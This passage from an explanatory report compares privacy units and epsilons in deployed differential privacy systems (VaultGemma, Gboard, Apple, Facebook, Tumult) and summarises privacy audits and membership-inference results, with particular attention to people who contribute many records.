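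Synthetic text usually reveals less than the model that wrote it. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) found that a planted text had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed through synthetic text as through the model. It also found that strange texts, which models memorise most readily, rarely affect what the model writes. An auditor therefore has to choose planted texts according to whether the insurer will release the model or synthetic text.

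### An audit of a merged unit

Aketi and colleagues audited Private Evolution, which merges each person's data. A server proposes candidate texts, and each of a user's records votes for the five most similar. The program averages each user's votes, clips the resulting vector to a fixed length and adds noise to the total across users. The candidates with the most votes then guide the next round of synthetic text.

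The planted users had 64 records each, and the stated user-level epsilon for one round was 1.695. After a million trials with each planted user and a million without, the audit gave these lower bounds:

| Planted user and candidates | Yelp reviews | Sentiment140 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Real user, ordinary candidates | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real user, strongest paraphrase attack | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Artificial user with random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

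Random strings worked best because the server could add candidates that would get almost no votes from other users' records. With ordinary text, other users' votes partly hid the planted user's votes. The highest bound is about two thirds of the stated epsilon, so all the bounds are consistent with it.

With this method, a person with many varied records can be harder to detect than one who repeats a subject. If all 64 of a user's reviews vote for the same five candidates, the averaged vector has a length of 0.45, and the program clips it to 0.1. If they vote for 320 different candidates, the length is 0.056, so the user contributes less than the limit allows.

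### Several privatised texts by one person

If the insurer privatises each of Ana's messages separately, an attacker may be able to combine the outputs. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for small businesses that disguise their prices and costs before asking a cloud language model for advice. The study used artificial firms with known figures and an attacker who knew the disguise method and each industry's typical figures.

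One disguise replaces each number with another but preserves the numbers' order. After one prompt, the attacker estimated the firm's profit margin to within five percentage points in 25.0 per cent of cases. After 16 prompts about the same figures, each with a new secret replacement rule, the attacker did so in 59.4 per cent of cases.

Another disguise multiplies each price by a secret random factor between 0.1 and 10. After seeing one prompt, an attacker can narrow the true price to a range whose highest value is 100 times its lowest. After 16 prompts that disguise the same price with new factors, that ratio typically falls to about 1.7, according to a formula that Li and colleagues derive, even if the attacker knows nothing about the industry.

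Reusing the same secret prevents much of this, because later prompts repeat what the attacker has already seen, whereas new randomness gives the attacker more independent evidence. With the order-preserving disguise, the share of margins the attacker recovered was 29.4 percentage points higher when the secret changed for every prompt than when it stayed the same. Ten separately privatised mentions of Ana's diabetes could help an attacker in a similar way, but one private text released in place of all ten would not.

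The percentages do not carry over directly to rewritten prose, because an attacker cannot combine sentences as easily as numbers. Most of the disguises also had no differential privacy guarantee, so composition gave no bound on their total leakage.

To combine outputs, the attacker must also know that they come from the same person. Removing Ana's name may not prevent this. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) cites older studies that identified the author of an undisguised text with over 90 per cent accuracy among 50 candidates and 25 per cent among 100,000. Private rewriting weakens stylistic clues but, as the SynTF experiments showed, does not always remove them.

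### Failed attacks and misleading averages

A weak attack can make an unsafe release look safe. Before Mitchell and colleagues developed their test, a common method was to count pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. That method gave a μ of 0.16 on the same synthetic emails for which their test gave 2.50. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) used a stronger attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* and also concluded that fine-tuned models leak substantially more than earlier tests suggested. Their attack checks whether fine-tuning has raised the probability of the correct token in places where the model predicts the wrong one.

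An attack can also put some people at high risk even when its average success is low. Suppose an attack always detects the 100 most prolific of an insurer's 10,000 customers but does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC would be 50.5 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. To measure the risk to heavy contributors, an auditor has to report their results separately.

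Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, found this kind of concentration among single records. With differential privacy, a tenth of the records typically accounted for about 40 per cent of the remaining leakage. For unusual records and those with rare labels, the best attacks still reached an AUROC of 55 to 65 per cent. The most exposed records differed between generators, and no feature of the records predicted which ones they would be, so an insurer could not remove them in advance. Each target appeared only once in the data, so the study does not show whether people with many records are over-represented in the most exposed tenth.

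### Measured leakage and the linear rule

The next table compares the linear rule with the results of attacks under differential privacy. The Enron rows assume about 250 training emails per person, the median after removing the attacker's share. An attack's AUROC also implies a minimum epsilon, because a guarantee of epsilon with a negligible delta limits AUROC to e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| Test | Stated epsilon | Epsilon per person by the linear rule | Attack result |
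|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues, about 250 emails | 2 per record | 500 | AUROC 64.7%, epsilon at least 0.6 |
| Kandpal and colleagues, about 250 emails | 32 per record | 8,000 | AUROC 67.9%, epsilon at least 0.7 |
| Noor and colleagues, 50 copies | 5 per record | 250 | No secrets recovered |
| Aketi and colleagues, 64 records | 1.695 per user | 1.695 | Epsilon at least 1.11 |

The minimum epsilons for Enron are estimated from a small group of people and don't account for chance, but they are far below the epsilons given by the linear rule. Raising the record-level epsilon sixteenfold increased AUROC by only about three percentage points, so the rule is a poor predictor of how well this particular attack works.

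Much of the gap probably arises because real attackers are weaker than the one in the proofs, who knows every other record and sees the model after each training step. Kandpal and colleagues' attacker saw only the finished model and had emails other than those used in training. One person's real emails also have gradients that point in different directions. Better accounting could not remove the whole gap, since Ganesh's training problem shows that epsilon can actually grow almost linearly.

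These experiments do not show how fast leakage grows with the number of records when training is private. Kandpal and colleagues varied the number of texts per person only in models trained without noise. Noor and colleagues varied the number of copies under DP-SGD, but the success rate was zero at every level, so there is no growth rate to compare with the linear rule.

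## Deployed systems: which unit organisations protect and what they disclose

Attacks show only part of the privacy a heavy contributor might lose, so people whose data a deployed system uses have to rely on the guarantee its operator states. Google and Apple have stated guarantees in which the protected unit is a stretch of text, a phone or a single typed emoji. The epsilons look comparable, but the protection for someone who contributes a lot differs greatly between these guarantees.

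### VaultGemma: a guarantee for each stretch of text

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on a 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles. The privacy guarantee for each sequence of 1,024 tokens is an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model's answers about a fact that appears in only one sequence will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw that sequence, but the model will generally be able to state a fact that appears in many sequences.

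Suppose ten of Ana's posts ended up in ten different sequences. The linear rule gives her an epsilon of 20, and delta rises to about 0.008. The comparison is between the real model and one trained without those ten sequences, including any text by other people in them. For 13 or more sequences, the general formula gives a delta above 1, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

The linear rule is probably too pessimistic here. *VaultGemma* lists a noise multiplier of 0.61, 100,000 steps and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. If the training data contained between 9 and 13 billion sequences, a rough direct calculation for ten of them gives an epsilon of 7 to 9 at the original delta. With so little noise per step, most of the privacy loss comes from rare steps in which a sequence stands out. Ten sequences make those steps more common without making the loss in each one ten times larger.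 Google has not published an epsilon for any group of sequences, such as those written by one person.

Copies of a document count as separate units. A single document could appear in the mixture up to seven times, although documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. The linear rule gives an epsilon of 14 for a short post that appears in seven sequences.

Google also tested the model for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. The model produced no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy produced some. The test detects copied passages, so it doesn't measure what the model has learned about a person from many differently worded texts.

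The product page for *VaultGemma* lists the sequence-level guarantee under the words "Helps ensure privacy compliance". That could mislead a buyer, because privacy laws generally protect people, and a person's information can be spread over many sequences.

### Gboard: a guarantee for each phone

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses small language models to suggest the next word. Google trains them by federated learning, which keeps the training text on users' phones. In each round, several thousand phones each train a copy of the model on their own text, clip the change in its weights to a fixed maximum length, and send back only that clipped change. The server combines the changes and adds noise to the result.

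Clipping treats everything typed on one phone as a single unit, much as user-level sampling does, so someone who types 5,000 messages gets the same epsilon as someone who types ten. The cap therefore applies to the number of rounds a phone may join instead of the number of messages.

A phone can take part in training only when it is charging and on an unmetered connection, so the server can't pick phones at random as DP-SGD requires. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a method that correlates the noise between rounds and does not need random sampling. Its privacy guarantee depends on how many rounds a phone joins and how far apart they are. A timer on each phone enforced a wait of two to six days between the rounds it joined.

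Epsilon depended heavily on the number of phones available. One US English model drew on about 15 million phones, and no phone joined more than two of its 1,360 training rounds. Its epsilon was 4.49 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. The Portuguese model for Portugal had only about 830,000 phones. Each round needed at least 6,500 of them, so phones had to return sooner, and some joined eight of the 530 rounds. That model's epsilon was 13.69.

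Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report a much lower epsilon of 0.994 for a Portuguese model that Google later trained in Brazil over 14 days. More than 12,000 phones took part in each of the 2,000 rounds, and each phone could join at most two rounds. Xu and Zhang describe the more than 30 Gboard models as the largest known use of user-level differential privacy in production.

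Each of these guarantees covers one training run and leaves out the runs used to tune settings. Users lose some privacy with each model their phone helps train. For Spain, Google announced an epsilon of 8.9 for a next-word model in 2022, 5.37 for its successor and 9.01 for a separate model that ranks candidate words during typing. If one phone took part in all three as often as the rules allowed, the total epsilon would be 23.3 by simple addition, or about 16 at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ by adding the zCDP values.

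*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that Google had trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee. The announcement lists no epsilons for the newer models. It also describes using a small model trained with differential privacy to choose synthetic text for a larger error-correction model. Because that step is post-processing, information about users' typing reaches the larger model only through the small one, which has a per-phone guarantee.

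### Apple: a guarantee for each record, renewed daily

Apple adds noise on the device, before any data reaches its servers. This is local differential privacy, and it protects users even from Apple. In 2017, Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* described how the company used it to find popular emojis, new words and websites that drain batteries. The privacy unit is one event, such as typing an emoji. For emojis and websites, epsilon was 4 per event.

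The phone adds fresh noise to each record, so the epsilons add up under composition. At an epsilon of 4 per record, ten emoji records have a combined bound of 40, and one record a day for a year has a bound of 1,460. Advanced composition doesn't lower these totals at an epsilon this large.

Each website report contains a single bit, chosen at random from a coded version of the site's address, and the phone flips that bit with a probability of only 1.8 per cent. One report rules out roughly half of the 250,000 sites on Apple's list. Someone who knew that 20 to 30 reports came from the same phone and concerned the same site could probably identify the site.

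Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, an earlier explanation of the company's per-record budget, acknowledged that many observations of one user could in theory reveal something about that user's activity. Apple tries to prevent this by limiting the number of records a device may send each day and removing the links between them. Records carry no device identifier, and the server discards IP addresses and any association between records. Removing the links makes an attack much harder, but users have to trust Apple to do it, and the mathematical guarantee for a person's combined records still weakens with each record.

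Before Apple published its epsilons, outside researchers worked them out from its software. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, decompiled the program, changed its settings files and watched which records it sent. They found an epsilon of 1 or 2 per record, which they considered normal for the research literature. The daily total was much higher:

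| Type of record | Epsilon per record | Records per day | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | 14 | 16 |

The privacy budget grew by 16 for each day since the user had opted in, with no overall limit. Macs did not yet send the records about links, so their actual maximum was 6 a day. On an iPhone with slightly older settings, the maximum was 14 a day, or 5,110 over a year.

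Unused budget also carried over. In an example by Tang and colleagues, a user types no emojis for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The device could send ten of these records in its next report and the other ten the following day, for a privacy loss of 10 each time. The limit of one emoji record per day was therefore a long-run average that a device could exceed on a given day.

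Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish its settings and let users adjust them. They noted that Apple could raise the permitted daily privacy loss without telling anyone, and that a test version of the next iPhone software had already raised it by at least 29. They studied software from 2016 and 2017, so their findings may not apply to current devices.

In 2025, Apple described newer uses of differential privacy. To learn which requests people type into Genmoji, its tool for making custom emojis, Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text. The devices sometimes give a random answer instead of the true one. To make realistic synthetic emails, Apple sends devices a set of candidates, and each device reports, again with noise, which candidate is closest to a sample of the user's recent emails.

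These designs could suit heavy users better than one record per emoji. A device gives one answer covering all the relevant prompts, whether its owner typed the fragment once or a hundred times. Further questions would still add to the privacy loss. Apple says that hundreds of people must use a term before it can be discovered, but the announcement gives no epsilon, no limit on the number of answers and no period over which a limit applies. Users therefore cannot calculate their total privacy loss.

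The following table compares Google's and Apple's figures. Google's have a delta of about 10⁻¹⁰, and Apple's have a delta of zero.

| System | Unit | Cap | Stated epsilon | Period covered | Heavy contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 2025 | Sequence of 1,024 tokens | None per person | 2 | One training run | Up to 20 for ten sequences, with a much larger delta |
| Gboard, US English, 2023 | Phone | 2 rounds | 4.49 | One training run | 4.49 |
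| Gboard, Portugal, 2023 | Phone | 8 rounds | 13.69 | One training run | 13.69 |
| Gboard, Brazil, 2024 | Phone | 2 rounds | 0.994 | One training run | 0.994 |
| Apple, iPhone settings found by Tang and colleagues | One record | 13 records a day on average | 1 or 2 | Renewed daily | Up to 5,110 in a year |
| Apple, emojis, 2017 | One record | Daily limit | 4 | Renewed daily | 1,460 in a year at one record a day |

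### Facebook: single actions, with a figure for most users

In 2020, Facebook and Social Science One, an academic partnership, gave researchers a dataset showing how often people had viewed, clicked and shared links on the site. The privacy unit was a single action, such as Ana sharing one article. Facebook also calculated the user-level guarantee this implied for 99 per cent of users, based on how many actions they had taken.

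The linear rule would overstate the loss for most of them. Facebook added separate Gaussian noise to each count, so the losses from actions on different links compose, and μ grows with the square root of the number of actions. Suppose a user at the 99th percentile had a μ of 0.1. An observer trying to tell whether that user was in the data would be wrong 48 per cent of the time. Someone with 100 times as many actions would have a μ of 1, rather than the 10 given by the linear rule, and the observer would be wrong 31 per cent of the time.

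Publishing a privacy-loss figure that covers most users is more informative than publishing only the figure for one action. Covering most users rather than all of them also avoids the extra noise needed to protect a few extremely active accounts equally. But those accounts receive weaker protection, and they may belong to people, such as campaigners, whose activity is particularly revealing.

### Database tools that cap each identifier

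An organisation that publishes statistics can let its database software enforce the cap on each person's contribution. The analyst names the column that identifies each person, and the software limits each identifier's contribution, then adds noise.

Google's engineers described such a system for SQL database queries in 2019. If the insurer counts messages by month, the system first combines each customer's rows for a month into one value and caps it. It then keeps each customer's values from only a fixed number of randomly chosen months. With limits of one message per month and three months per customer, Ana's ten messages in ten months add at most one to each of three counts. The noise is set to cover all three counts together, so the stated epsilon applies to all her messages together.

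Tumult, a privacy software company, added a similar feature to its Tumult Analytics program. In its example, a social media company wants to publish statistics on how people use its app, and the analyst limits each identifier to three rows. A user with 5,000 rows then gets the same epsilon as a user with three, but the published figures leave out 4,997 of the first user's rows.

Tumult names the US Census Bureau, the Internal Revenue Service and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among its customers. Most Wikipedia readers have no account, so Wikimedia cannot cap page views by account. Its daily counts of page views by country include at most ten distinct pages per device per day. Someone who reads 50 articles in a day has the same daily guarantee as someone who reads ten. The guarantee restarts each day, as Apple's does, so after a month the bound on a daily reader's privacy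 loss is about 30 times the one-day bound.

### Accounts and people

User-level privacy usually protects an account or a device, not a person. Ponomareva and colleagues say that real datasets essentially never label every record with a permanent identifier for each person connected to it.

If Ana has a personal account and a work account, an epsilon of 1 per account becomes 2 for her, and delta becomes 3.7 times as large. A contribution cap also applies to each account separately, so with a cap of three rows she could contribute six.

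Xu and colleagues state that someone whose typing on several devices helps train a Gboard model gets a weaker guarantee than the published one. With two phones, the zCDP parameter quadruples, which raises epsilon for the US English model from 4.49 to about 9.6 at the same delta. If a family shares one tablet, though, the guarantee covers everyone's typing together, which is stronger than protecting each person separately.

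Accounts usually correspond to people much more closely than documents do, so even an imperfect identifier is far more useful than none. Few people have more than a handful of accounts or phones, while the busiest Enron sender had thousands of training records.

### What the guidelines recommend

Ponomareva and colleagues advise using privacy units at least as large as a user whenever possible. They think record-level privacy has limited meaning in most real applications. When an organisation can't identify all of a person's records, they recommend that it publish a description of the compromise with the data.

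Their guide, which appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, sorts epsilons into three tiers:

| Epsilon | Formal protection | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Strong | Results may be too inaccurate to use |
| Above 1 and up to 10 | Reasonable | Audits and careful data preparation strongly encouraged |
| Above 10 | Weak or none | Audits and careful data preparation essential |

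These tiers apply when the unit is a user, or when each user contributes at most one record. Gboard's model for Brazil belongs in the first tier if each person has one phone, and the model for Portugal belongs in the third. VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 is not enough to place it in the second tier, because the guarantee covers a single sequence and one person's text may fill many sequences.

For organisations that cap each user at k records, the guide repeats the faulty method of dividing both epsilon and delta by k. For DP-SGD, it also refers readers to the more exact accounting by Charles and colleagues, which avoids the problem.

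In the final version of its guidelines, Special Publication 800-226 (March 2025), NIST treats the privacy unit as part of the guarantee, to be judged together with epsilon. This matters when an organisation compares products, because a supplier could advertise a lower epsilon just by protecting a smaller unit.

### The case for smaller units

The strongest practical reason for protecting a smaller unit is that authorship may be unknown. VaultGemma's training data came from many sources, including web pages, which often name no author or quote several people. In its announcement, Google described sequences as a natural choice for such a mixture but said user-level privacy would be better where data clearly maps to users. The insurer could not use the same justification, because every message it holds has a customer number.

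Under local privacy, each phone must add enough noise to hide its own contribution before sending anything, so the total noise is much larger than when a trusted server adds it once. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that training with user-level local privacy needs about n² users to match the accuracy a trusted server reaches with n. A model that needs 10,000 phones with a trusted server would therefore need about 100 million without one. They regard user-level local privacy as currently impractical for training on phones. Apple's choice of a smaller unit therefore gives up some protection for heavy users in return for hiding the raw data from Apple.

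Newer hardware may reduce this conflict. Google has begun to process some data in secure enclaves, sealed parts of a server that even its operator cannot inspect. Phones send encrypted data that only an approved program can read, and that program adds the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues report that Google has used this method to discover new words typed in Gboard and to count the topics of recordings in Android's Recorder app. So far, Google has used it mainly for statistics, not model training.

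Protecting larger units can also make the results useless, because there are fewer of them. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of a large language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. A group of hospitals might have that many patients but never that many hospitals, so it could protect each patient but probably not each hospital as a whole.

VaultGemma shows that protecting even a unit as small as one sequence can make a model less accurate. It answered 11 per cent of questions correctly on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, compared with 40 per cent for a similar Gemma model trained without privacy. Google compares its overall performance with that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Protecting people who each contributed hundreds of sequences at the same epsilon would require more noise, computation or data.

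A smaller unit may also be enough if the most important secret, such as a password, appears in only one message. Smaller units also let the insurer keep more of its data. In some applications, Ponomareva and colleagues accept units between a record and a person, such as everything one user wrote in a month, particularly if the organisation also tests the system with realistic attacks. A one-month unit would fully cover a customer who described an illness in ten messages during one month, but it would cover Ana less well because she mentioned her diabetes in ten different months.

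An organisation can report guarantees for more than one unit. Ponomareva and colleagues note that some methods support a strong guarantee for each record and a weaker one for each user at the same time. After a single training run with a contribution cap, the insurer could publish the epsilon for customers with one, five and ten messages without adding extra noise. Ana and Ben could each look up the figure that applies to them.
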